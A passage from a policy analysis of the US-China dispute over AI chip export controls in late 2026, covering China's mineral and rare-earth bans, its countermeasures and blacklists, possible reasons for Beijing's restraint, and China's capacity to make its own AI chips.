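| US imports of oxide, 2025 | Not listed | 17,000 kg | 39,000 tonnes |
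| Average price, 2024 | $439 per kg | $1,991 per kg | $10.24 per pound |
| Average price, 2025 | $580 per kg | $4,100 per kg | $25 per pound |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled under China's ban and cost only about 30 per cent more. This is surprising because China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, the raw metal that other companies refine. One reason is that the United States needs very little gallium. Its reported consumption in 2025 was about 19 tonnes, roughly 2 per cent of China's output.

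Most of this gallium had not come directly from China even before the ban. According to Schnebele, China supplied 18 per cent of American gallium metal imports in 2021–24, less than Canada or Japan. Canada has no primary production, so its exports must come from recycled material or from metal produced elsewhere, mostly in China. The clause on re-exports should have closed this route. The 2025 figures suggest it did not, although buyers may also have been running down stocks held outside China.

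Germanium supply suffered more than this, with American imports of the metal falling by two-thirds, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers stocked up before possible tariffs on Canada, a major supplier. The price of the metal in Europe climbed from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October, so China's ban on sales to the United States also hurt buyers elsewhere.

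Antimony had the largest effect on American costs. If American users had paid the higher average price for all of the roughly 45,000 tonnes they consumed in 2025, they would have spent nearly $1.5 billion more. The same calculation for gallium metal imports gives about $3.5 million. The antimony figure is a rough upper limit, since some buyers had contracts at older prices and the price had started rising in August 2024, when China announced its first antimony restrictions. Even so, the comparison shows that a country's share of world output is a poor guide to how much its ban will cost others.

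Supply of antimony did not collapse either. Imports of antimony oxide rose by more than half, and some of it may have been Chinese material that reached the United States through third countries. Klochko reports that the price peaked at $27.50 a pound in June 2025 and fell to $20.30 by November. In June 2026 it was about $14.50 in the United States, $11.80 in Europe and $7.66 in China, according to Shanghai Metals Market figures cited by the investment site Crux Investor.

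That price gap is one measure of what the controls cost China. Seven months after MOFCOM suspended the ban, Chinese antimony producers were selling at home for about half of what American buyers paid. China's worldwide germanium exports also fell, from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same period of 2025. At each year's average European price, those exports would have been worth about $51 million and $31 million, so higher prices offset part of the decline. Both sums are trivial for an economy of China's size.

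The suspension did not affect the metals equally. In December 2025, the first full month after it began, Chinese exports of wrought gallium were 130 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026). Exports of wrought germanium were 69 per cent lower, according to its *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026). One month of data is weak evidence, but MOFCOM can restrict supply without a ban by approving export licences slowly.

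The bigger drawback for China is that each ban encourages competitors. The US Department of War granted $29.9 million for a plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste, and conditionally awarded $80 million to an antimony mine in Idaho. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Most of these projects will take years to produce much. If they succeed, the threat of a ban will give Beijing less and less leverage.

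### Rare-earth controls

China's rare-earth controls could be much more damaging. They have the same legal basis as the mineral ban and come in two layers. The truce paused only the second layer.

MOFCOM introduced the first set of export controls in April 2025, during the tariff conflict. According to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026), these controls required licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium and other rare earths, including their alloys, compounds and oxides. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures, so electric motor makers depend on them. Within weeks, carmakers outside China were short of magnets, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. The Straits Times credits Beijing's mineral controls with helping make Washington back down that year.

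The second layer, from October 2025, added more elements and extended Chinese controls to goods made abroad. A Japanese company shipping $1,000 of magnets to Texas would have needed MOFCOM's permission if the magnets contained as little as a dollar's worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. The ministry also planned to review applications individually if the materials were for making advanced chips, at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. This layer resembles the American chip controls more than Beijing's other tools do, and it could affect Nvidia's suppliers directly.

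The practical effect of China's rare-earth controls on foreign-made goods is unknown because the truce came before they were due to start, in December 2025. MOFCOM would have had trouble tracing tiny amounts of rare earths through factories in other countries. It would also have risked a dispute with Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose companies would have needed its licences. Chinese magnet makers would have lost foreign sales if customers had redesigned their products or found other suppliers. The threat alone still made rare earths a central subject at Busan.

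The pause on the October controls lasts until 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires. As with the mineral ban, China could let the pause run out without announcing anything new. The consequences would be harder to contain, because the controls would affect many countries that had no part in the remote-access rule.

### The measures of August 2026

China did retaliate against the United States during the truce. On 5 August 2026 it announced what *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) calls its broadest package of countermeasures since the previous October. The package had five parts:

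- MOFCOM tightened export controls on drones, their main components and related technology bound for the United States. Officials now review each export individually, and exporters cannot use simplified licences.
- It barred organisations and individuals in China from dealing with six American entities that had helped enforce US sanctions over Xinjiang, the region where Washington accuses China of using forced labour.
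- It did the same to Compliance Testing, an Arizona company that had assisted the US communications regulator with measures against Chinese products.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.
- China's certification authority suspended factory inspections that American agencies had been carrying out for Chinese certification bodies.

None of these measures concerned chips. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), MOFCOM was responding to American restrictions on Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers, submarine cables, robots and power inverters. Beijing chose targets close to the original grievances. For example, it sanctioned an American testing laboratory after Washington had restricted Chinese ones.

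The drone controls took effect at once. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that MOFCOM justified them by citing national security and non-proliferation, as it had for the mineral ban. The controls probably cost China little in sales of finished drones, which the United States was already restricting. Components matter more, because American drone makers that buy Chinese motors or batteries now depend on MOFCOM's decisions, and their Chinese suppliers risk losing them as customers.

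*Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* cites the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that the Xinjiang sanctions were China's first against companies for helping to enforce the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, the American law that bans most imports from the region. Importers hire such companies to trace where their cotton or polysilicon comes from. If tracing firms avoid China for fear of sanctions, importers will find it harder to prove that their goods are legal in the United States, and Chinese factories could lose orders.

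MOFCOM described the package as "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations. Xi still went to Washington seven weeks later, and the truce survived. The ministry also warned in August that it would take more countermeasures if the United States insisted on new restrictions on Chinese entities. The remote-access rule is arguably such a restriction, but no second package had followed by early December. MOFCOM does not appear to have withdrawn the first package.

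### Draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, a month before the remote-access rule, MOFCOM proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would not cover offering them to foreign users through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that developers had already made public through open-source releases or papers.

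China has controlled exports of AI technology before. In August 2020, when the United States was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation systems to its list of restricted technologies. This gave it a say over any sale that included the app's algorithm. The restriction had a large effect because an American buyer wanted the algorithm and could not easily replace it.

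The new draft gives Beijing less power over American companies. They mostly use Chinese AI by downloading open-weight models, and the draft exempts what is already public. The draft could burden Chinese developers instead. A company that wanted to run one of its restricted models in Malaysia might need MOFCOM's permission to send the model there, while the data centre needed a BIS licence for the chips.

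The controls were still a draft in early December. But exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Given its timing, the draft cannot have been a response to the remote-access rule, but MOFCOM could respond by making the final version stricter. For example, it could require a licence for new open-weight releases, which have a simplified procedure under the draft.

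### Three blacklists

MOFCOM can also punish individual foreign organisations, and it has more than one way of doing so.

| List | Legal source | Main effect | A recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control list | Export Control Law of 2020 | Chinese exporters may not supply dual-use items | Ten American organisations, June 2026 |
| Unreliable entity list | Ministry rules of 2020 | Limits on trade with China and investment there | TechInsights, October 2025 |
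| Countermeasure list | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 | People and organisations in China may not deal with the target | Seven American organisations, August 2026 |

The export control list works much like the American Entity List. A listed drone maker in California, for example, could no longer buy Chinese components with military uses. China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) reported the June additions on 22 June.

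MOFCOM can blacklist a company quickly, choose a small target or a large one, and remove it later. Blacklisting does China little harm when the target sells almost nothing there, as is often the case with American defence contractors, but it also does the target little harm unless it needs Chinese parts. Blacklisting TechInsights, the chip analysis company, hurt the industry more, since cutting it off from Chinese partners could make it harder for foreign governments to judge how advanced Huawei's chips are.

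This tool is poorly suited to the obvious targets for retaliation over the remote-access rule. American officials wrote the rule, and sanctioning them would be a serious political step while the presidents were still meeting. The companies that apply the rule are chip suppliers and data centre operators. If MOFCOM blacklisted Oracle for ending a lease with Tencent, Tencent would still lose the chips, and other Chinese customers might have to give up Oracle's services too.

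### Investigations of American companies

Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, China's market regulator can fine companies, impose conditions on them and delay international mergers. It opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the BIS controls that prompted the mineral ban. The case concerned the conditions the regulator had set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

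An antitrust case lets Beijing pressure a company without officially calling it retaliation. The regulator can keep the case open for years, and the uncertainty may hurt the company even without a fine. The White House said after the Busan meeting that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, so a new case would be easy to present as a breach of the truce, whatever reason the regulator gave.

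Nvidia is also a less useful target than it was in 2024. It has stopped shipping H200s to China, so threatening its Chinese sales would put less pressure on it. Companies that still depend on the Chinese market, such as Apple and Qualcomm, would have more to lose, but they also employ people in China or supply Chinese phone makers, so retaliating against them would do more harm to China itself.

MOFCOM can use investigations like the one it opened into American chip measures in September 2025 to prepare the legal ground for import restrictions. Its August 2026 investigation of printers and copiers could lead to limits on foreign machines in Chinese offices, which would hurt Japanese manufacturers as well as American ones.

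### Rules against complying with foreign sanctions

China's remaining legal option is to act against companies that obey American restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law prohibits organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies, and it lets the victims sue for damages in Chinese courts. MOFCOM can also order companies in China not to comply with foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing business with third countries, under blocking rules it issued in January 2021.

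The remote-access rule closely matches the situation these Chinese rules describe. Suppose a server maker with factories in China and Malaysia has an order from a Malaysian data centre that has a large Chinese customer, and BIS has not granted a licence. If the server maker delivers, it breaks American law and may lose access to Nvidia chips. If it refuses, the Chinese customer could sue it in China, where a court can seize its assets.

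This power depends on how much business the company has in China. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese staff or property could ignore a Shanghai court's judgment, but could not easily give up American chips. A multinational with large Chinese factories is more exposed, and might move some of them elsewhere in response. Even a successful lawsuit would give the customer money rather than compute.

Beijing has expanded this body of law since April 2026 with six decrees on how companies operating in China may do business there and abroad, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* (2026). On 30 November the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the US Trade Representative issued a joint advisory about the decrees. It warned American companies of threats to their property and higher risks to their executives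 and employees in China, but imposed no new sanctions.

China denies that the decrees are aimed at any particular country. A MOFCOM spokesperson called them defensive on 1 December and told companies that follow Chinese law not to worry, Xinhua reports. The spokesperson cited a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which 92 per cent of responding American companies said their Chinese business was profitable. Profitability does not answer the advisory's main concern, that companies may be unable to obey both governments when their laws conflict.

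### No countermeasure by early December

MOFCOM used the same statement to complain about American export controls more generally. It blamed "bullying and overbearing" American measures for the risks to businesses and urged Washington to stop introducing restrictions against China, according to AsiaOne's *China says US business risk advisory distorts facts* (2026). It also said American measures went against the two presidents' consensus, as it had said of the remote-access rule two weeks earlier.

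The statement was a protest and announced no retaliation. Beijing does not appear to have taken any countermeasure expressly tied to the remote-access rule by early December. The conditional threat that Global Times had reported on 17 November remained in place.

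## Why Beijing has not retaliated

Beijing appears to be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the remote-access rule, while relying on Xi's relationship with Trump to prevent further restrictions. The Straits Times called this a "long game" on 25 November, citing Chinese and American analysts, but no Chinese official has confirmed it. Other possible explanations are that retaliation would hurt China too much, that Beijing mainly wants time to reduce its dependence on the United States, and that the rule helps Chinese chipmakers by pushing companies away from Nvidia.

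### The "long game"

The account closest to the Chinese government comes from Zhou Mi, the researcher at MOFCOM's think tank. He told The Straits Times that Beijing wanted to uphold the two presidents' consensus and recognised that US agencies had "different practices". He said China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. China's response, he said, would depend on how much American actions hurt its interests, especially those of Chinese companies. He added that China had "many options" and could still act later.

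Beijing has reason to wait because much of the harm depends on decisions that BIS has yet to make. Tencent can keep using the 100,000 chips it leases from Oracle if BIS licenses the lease, but could lose them in February if BIS refuses. Retaliating in November could have made American officials less willing to grant such licences. But waiting also has a downside, since banks and suppliers have already pulled back from data centres with Chinese customers.

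Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said China was trying to stop the chip dispute from damaging the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip move went further. Zhou's reasoning suggests that strict enforcement of the existing rule could be enough to prompt retaliation, while Zhao spoke of a new American measure. If BIS refuses most licences in February but adds no new controls, China could have reason to retaliate under Zhou's account but not under Zhao's.

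Domestic politics gives Xi another reason to avoid a trade war. The Communist Party will hold a leadership congress in autumn 2027, where observers widely expect him to secure a fourth term. He is also still purging senior officials. On 24 November, the day MOFCOM extended the mineral pause, China announced an investigation into a member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. He was the fourth member investigated in the current five-year cycle. A trade war would add to Xi's problems, although a leader facing a party congress may not want to look weak. Beijing has reduced the risk of looking weak by saying little about chips since the summit.

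Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, gave more weight to the presidents' relationship. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said after the Shenzhen meeting. In her view, officials in Beijing blame the new curbs partly on divisions inside the US administration, so they have reason to stay on good terms with Trump. She thought China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Xi's team should "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before the G20 summit in Florida in December. Xi could ask Trump for changes at the summit, which takes place two months before existing data centres need licences.

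### The split in Washington

Beijing has good evidence that the administration is divided. In public, the Commerce Department attributed its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Bessent blamed Commerce for failing to act against Megaspeed. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a 2 December note by the research firm Rhodium Group, also refers to reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS.

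Trump did not choose between the friendly and confrontational approaches to China. As he left for Asia on 16 November, he said, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." He took Lutnick with him, although senior White House officials had discussed whether to push the commerce secretary out, AsiaOne reported. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Trump had allowed the rule without committing himself to a tougher policy.

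The two camps are less clearly divided than Trump's remark suggests. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, said on 20 November that the United States did not need to further restrict sales of older Nvidia chips to China. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

Those sales could be worth a lot to China. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released details of the licences that BIS had approved by 11 May. They covered 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000.

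Retaliation could lead Washington to cancel the licences it has approved for H200 sales to China. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the approved chips would provide nearly as much computing power as the 1 million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies are renting abroad this year. But the approvals were not completed sales, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. Beijing has also blocked many from entering the country, so China would benefit only if both governments let the chips through.

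Chinese officials have been careful not to blame Trump personally. In *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026), Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the China podcast Sinica, says the Foreign Ministry denied the espionage allegation against Alice Huang but left speculation about American motives to the nationalist Global Times. Officials also avoided discussing any role Trump might have played.

Some Chinese commentators think supporters of a tougher China policy engineered the scandal. One Shanghai observer told Kuo that these supporters had timed the leaks to stop Trump from agreeing to Chinese demands in Shenzhen. Kuo agrees that one of them probably leaked the espionage assessment, but rejects the observer's claim that several Western newspapers took part in the plot. Kuo was describing commentators, but if officials in Beijing hold a similar view, they may think that retaliating would give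 Trump's more hawkish advisers the confrontation they want.

### Huang's return to Nvidia

Trump said on 16 November that he would not mind seeing Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied the company to bring him back. Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he had resigned. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had also offered to let administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

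Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA official for East Asia now at Georgetown University, called this "a huge victory" for China. He told The Straits Times that Trump had shown he believed in technology exports to China, whatever other officials wanted. Wilder thought MOFCOM had probably planned the mineral extension before Huang's return, but might have announced it several days early to send Trump a message. Soon after the announcement, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets.

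The Straits Times found no evidence that either step was connected to Huang, and Zhao denied that China was rewarding Huang's return. The mineral extension's two-month length supports Zhao's denial, because it matches the truce extension the two sides agreed in September, and MOFCOM may simply have followed that agreement. The Boeing order also helped fulfil a promise China made in May. Neither step looks like a large new concession in exchange for Huang.

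Huang's return has also done little for Chinese companies so far. The remote-access rule is unchanged, and at the end of November Chinese companies were still rethinking plans that depended on H200s. Huang can argue for chip sales again, but he has less credibility in Congress than before the scandal.

### Huang's testimony to Congress

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Huang then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He admitted that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

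Huang said the smuggling took place after Nvidia sold its chips to computer manufacturers. Nvidia had developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help identify and locate chips, but he warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversaw companies that rented out its chips, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang answered that the renters were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem". His answer suggests BIS will struggle to enforce the rule, because suppliers need to know who is using the chips.

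He still argued that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable". Bessent and Trump had defended a similar position two weeks earlier, so her objection applied to the administration's policy as well as Nvidia's.

The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a practice that the rule restricts. "This cannot be tolerated," he said. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" of putting profit before security. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Trump would therefore face criticism from both parties if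 he eased the rule for Xi.

During the hearing, Trump wrote online that the federal investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise". He added that Huang should be able to continue his work if the investigation found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

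### Calls for tighter controls

On 29 November, four days before the Senate hearing, Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, told CNN that controls would be "tightened up" if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised more rigorous procedures for selling the next generation of advanced chips, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

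Huang's admission comes close to meeting Hassett's condition, although smuggled Nvidia chips are not necessarily the most advanced ones. Trade data also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares Chinese and Taiwanese records of server trade. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade by value as Taiwan does.

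The records include ordinary servers that anyone can legally export to China, so this gap alone does not prove smuggling. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues say is possible only if many contain AI chips. From these prices and private data, they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

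Other White House officials seemed less eager to conclude that Hassett's condition had been met. AP's *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) reported on 30 November that they were playing down the risk that advanced chips had reached the wrong hands. The administration had not announced another major chip control by 4 December, but it had issued the warning to American businesses in China on 30 November. MOFCOM responded to that warning only with a protest.

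Congress may be harder for Beijing to influence. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats both want tighter limits after Huang's return. According to Tao, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said on 29 November that he expected bipartisan support for chip-control legislation in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress from January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, said Beijing sensed that "there might be a storm coming".

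Legislation could limit the concessions Xi can get from Trump. If Trump wants a deal, BIS can amend the remote-access rule or grant licences, but he cannot repeal a law himself. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, and write that "the status quo is not coming back", even though Huang is returning.

The administration's next scheduled test is on 17 December, when Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily. Senators are likely to ask why Commerce approved so many H200s and did not blacklist Megaspeed sooner. His answers could increase pressure to withdraw the licences.

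### What good relations with Trump can achieve

Xi's rapport with Trump did not prevent the remote-access rule, which came out three days before their third meeting of the year. AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings too. He may see such restrictions as leverage, in which case he might ease the rule as part of a larger agreement. But there is no public sign that he offered to do so in Shenzhen.

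The US-China relationship could still affect how officials enforce the rule and whether they add to it. To test how much this might matter, Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies at home and abroad under two scenarios. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the remote-access controls, stop smuggling and withdraw H200 licences.

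| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would more than triple the American lead in 2030 if China's chip industry grew slowly, but less than double it if the industry grew quickly. Good relations with Trump are therefore most valuable to Beijing while Chinese factories cannot make enough chips. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two.

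It expects this partly because American officials worry about Chinese retaliation. That worry gives Beijing a reason not to carry out its threats. The mineral ban can discourage new US controls while MOFCOM keeps it suspended, but once MOFCOM reimposes it, Washington has less to lose by tightening controls.

### The cost of retaliating

Cost seems to be only part of the reason China has not retaliated. The direct cost of the mineral ban was small, and China's threats over rare earths helped make Washington back down in 2025. The greater danger is how the United States would respond.

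*Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (Hass, 2026), a September analysis for Brookings, uses a test from Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser. To have "escalation dominance" in an economic conflict, a country must supply something the other side needs and cannot quickly replace, and must be able to block or tolerate retaliation. China meets the first condition with rare earths and the United States with advanced chips, but Singh thinks neither has escalation dominance because neither meets both conditions.

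Washington may soon have grounds for new tariffs on China. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity by the end of the year. The investigation falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that any new tariffs would not push the overall rate above the level in the existing deal with China. If the truce collapsed, Washington would have less reason to keep to that limit.

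China retaliated in August with sanctions and drone controls, and the truce survived. Fear of escalation may explain why Beijing has not revived its rare-earth controls, but it does not explain why MOFCOM has not blacklisted any more American companies. The ministry may still do so, since its August measures also came after a long delay.

### Time to build strength

Hass argues that Beijing wants to buy time and isn't counting on a breakthrough with Trump. Chinese leaders think their country's position is improving, so they want to concede as little as possible in exchange for a period of calm. They also expect American pressure to continue after Trump leaves office in January 2029, and possibly to resume before then. In early 2020, Trump praised a new trade agreement with China but soon blamed the country for the pandemic.

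China's behaviour before the rule fits this argument well. Trump had hoped China would buy 500 Boeing aircraft during his May visit, but it signalled that it would buy 200. China also made smaller farm and energy commitments than expected, and US officials complained that it was only partly keeping its promises on rare earths. Xi received Trump more warmly in November, with a hug at the airport, but that gesture required no concessions from China.

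Hass wrote two months before the rule, so he was not explaining China's response to it. He says Chinese officials encourage frequent meetings because they think Trump is less likely to change course if he is closely involved in the relationship. Beijing can therefore use its rapport with Trump to gain time without expecting him to settle the chip dispute.

Political caution may also slow any response. About half of the senior leaders of China's armed forces were dismissed or disappeared between 2022 and February 2026, according to an analysis Hass cites. The anti-corruption campaign has also reached officials who make economic and foreign policy. They have good reason to avoid proposing a bold measure unless Xi has asked for one. But MOFCOM prepared a large package in August, so caution is probably a minor factor.

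### China's own chip policy

Beijing could also be holding back partly because it wants to replace Nvidia. Ma Jihua, the telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts accused Washington of using the Huang scandal as a pretext for tighter controls, but the article also presents those controls as a boost for Chinese chips.

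Beijing's treatment of the H200 shows that it is willing to give up some American compute for this goal. According to Hass, Beijing approved no purchases during Trump's May visit or immediately afterwards, even though Trump had been criticized at home for allowing the sales. By early September it had quietly let several large companies buy limited quantities.

Beijing still had reason to object to the remote-access rule. Beijing's limits on H200s protected the Chinese market for domestic chips, while companies such as Alibaba could still train their best models on Nvidia chips abroad. The rule disrupts that arrangement. A commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concludes that China wants to push Nvidia out eventually but needs its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. China's policy of favoring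 domestic chips may make the loss of access easier to accept, but it is unlikely to be the main reason Beijing has not retaliated.

### Evidence to watch for

China's actions so far fit several of these explanations. The next few months should help to separate them.

| Main reason for restraint | Likely Chinese behaviour |
|---|---|
| Waiting for enforcement | Retaliation if BIS refuses licences for large Chinese customers |
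| Relying on Trump | A request to ease the chip rule at the G20, and concessions in return |
| Fear of escalation | Only small countermeasures, even if BIS enforces the rule strictly |
| Buying time | Repeated extensions of the truce, with few concessions |
| Promoting Chinese chips | Continued limits on H200s, and little effort to restore rentals abroad |

The terms of another truce extension on 10 January would reveal more than the extension itself, which Beijing could want for almost any of these reasons. If China agreed to buy many more aircraft or soybeans and Washington relaxed the rule, the bet on Trump would look sound. If China offered little and received only more time, Hass's explanation would be more convincing.

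BIS's licensing decisions around 17 February should provide better evidence of whether Beijing is waiting for enforcement. If the agency refuses to let Oracle keep serving Tencent, Chinese companies will suffer the kind of harm that Zhou said would determine Beijing's response. By then, MOFCOM will also have decided whether to let the mineral ban return on 28 January. If it extends the pause again and does nothing after large Chinese customers lose access to their chips, waiting for enforcement will no longer be a good explanation for its restraint.

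## China's capacity to make its own AI chips

Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, slightly less than the 1 million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks Chinese companies are renting abroad this year. Huawei made many of these chips with foreign memory that it had stockpiled and cannot easily replace.

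### The supply chain

The main steps in making an AI chip are designing it, printing the processor, producing the memory and packaging the parts together. China is strongest in design and packaging.

Besides Huawei, Chinese designers include Cambricon, the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, and smaller companies such as Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads. Most of them have no factories, so they need a foundry to agree to make their chips.

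A foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers about 30 centimetres across, then cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. China's leading foundry, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced printing machines because of American and allied export controls. It uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times to print finer detail, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

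Defects also limit the size of the dies. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of a production line's small phone dies work, only 12 per cent of its 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the same formula, about 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies made for Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, would work, compared with about 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies made for its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

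SMIC should still have enough capacity for the processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size, and each chip needs two. If 35 per cent of the dies worked, SMIC could make 1.5 million chips from about 60,000 wafers, or one month's production at the 2026 rate. That would leave ample capacity for the phone processors and other companies' AI chips it also has to make.

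Other evidence suggests a tighter supply. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. But the 98 per cent figure covers the whole company, so it does not show how full the advanced lines are. The long waits could also come from a shortage of memory.

Memory limits Huawei's AI chip production more than any other step. An AI chip constantly moves data between its processor and its memory, and ordinary memory is too slow for many tasks. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires connecting the two. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. US controls have cut Chinese AI chipmakers off from these suppliers' latest products.

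Chinese companies prepared for this by buying about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the controls took effect. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips if none had failed. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

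In the last step, a packaging company mounts the processor and memory on a base that connects them. Chinese firms such as JCET have decades of experience in packaging, and much of the equipment is outside the US controls. But the work gets harder as packages get larger, and one bad connection can waste several good dies and expensive memory stacks.

### Production in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output starts from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for the chips' speed.

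| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
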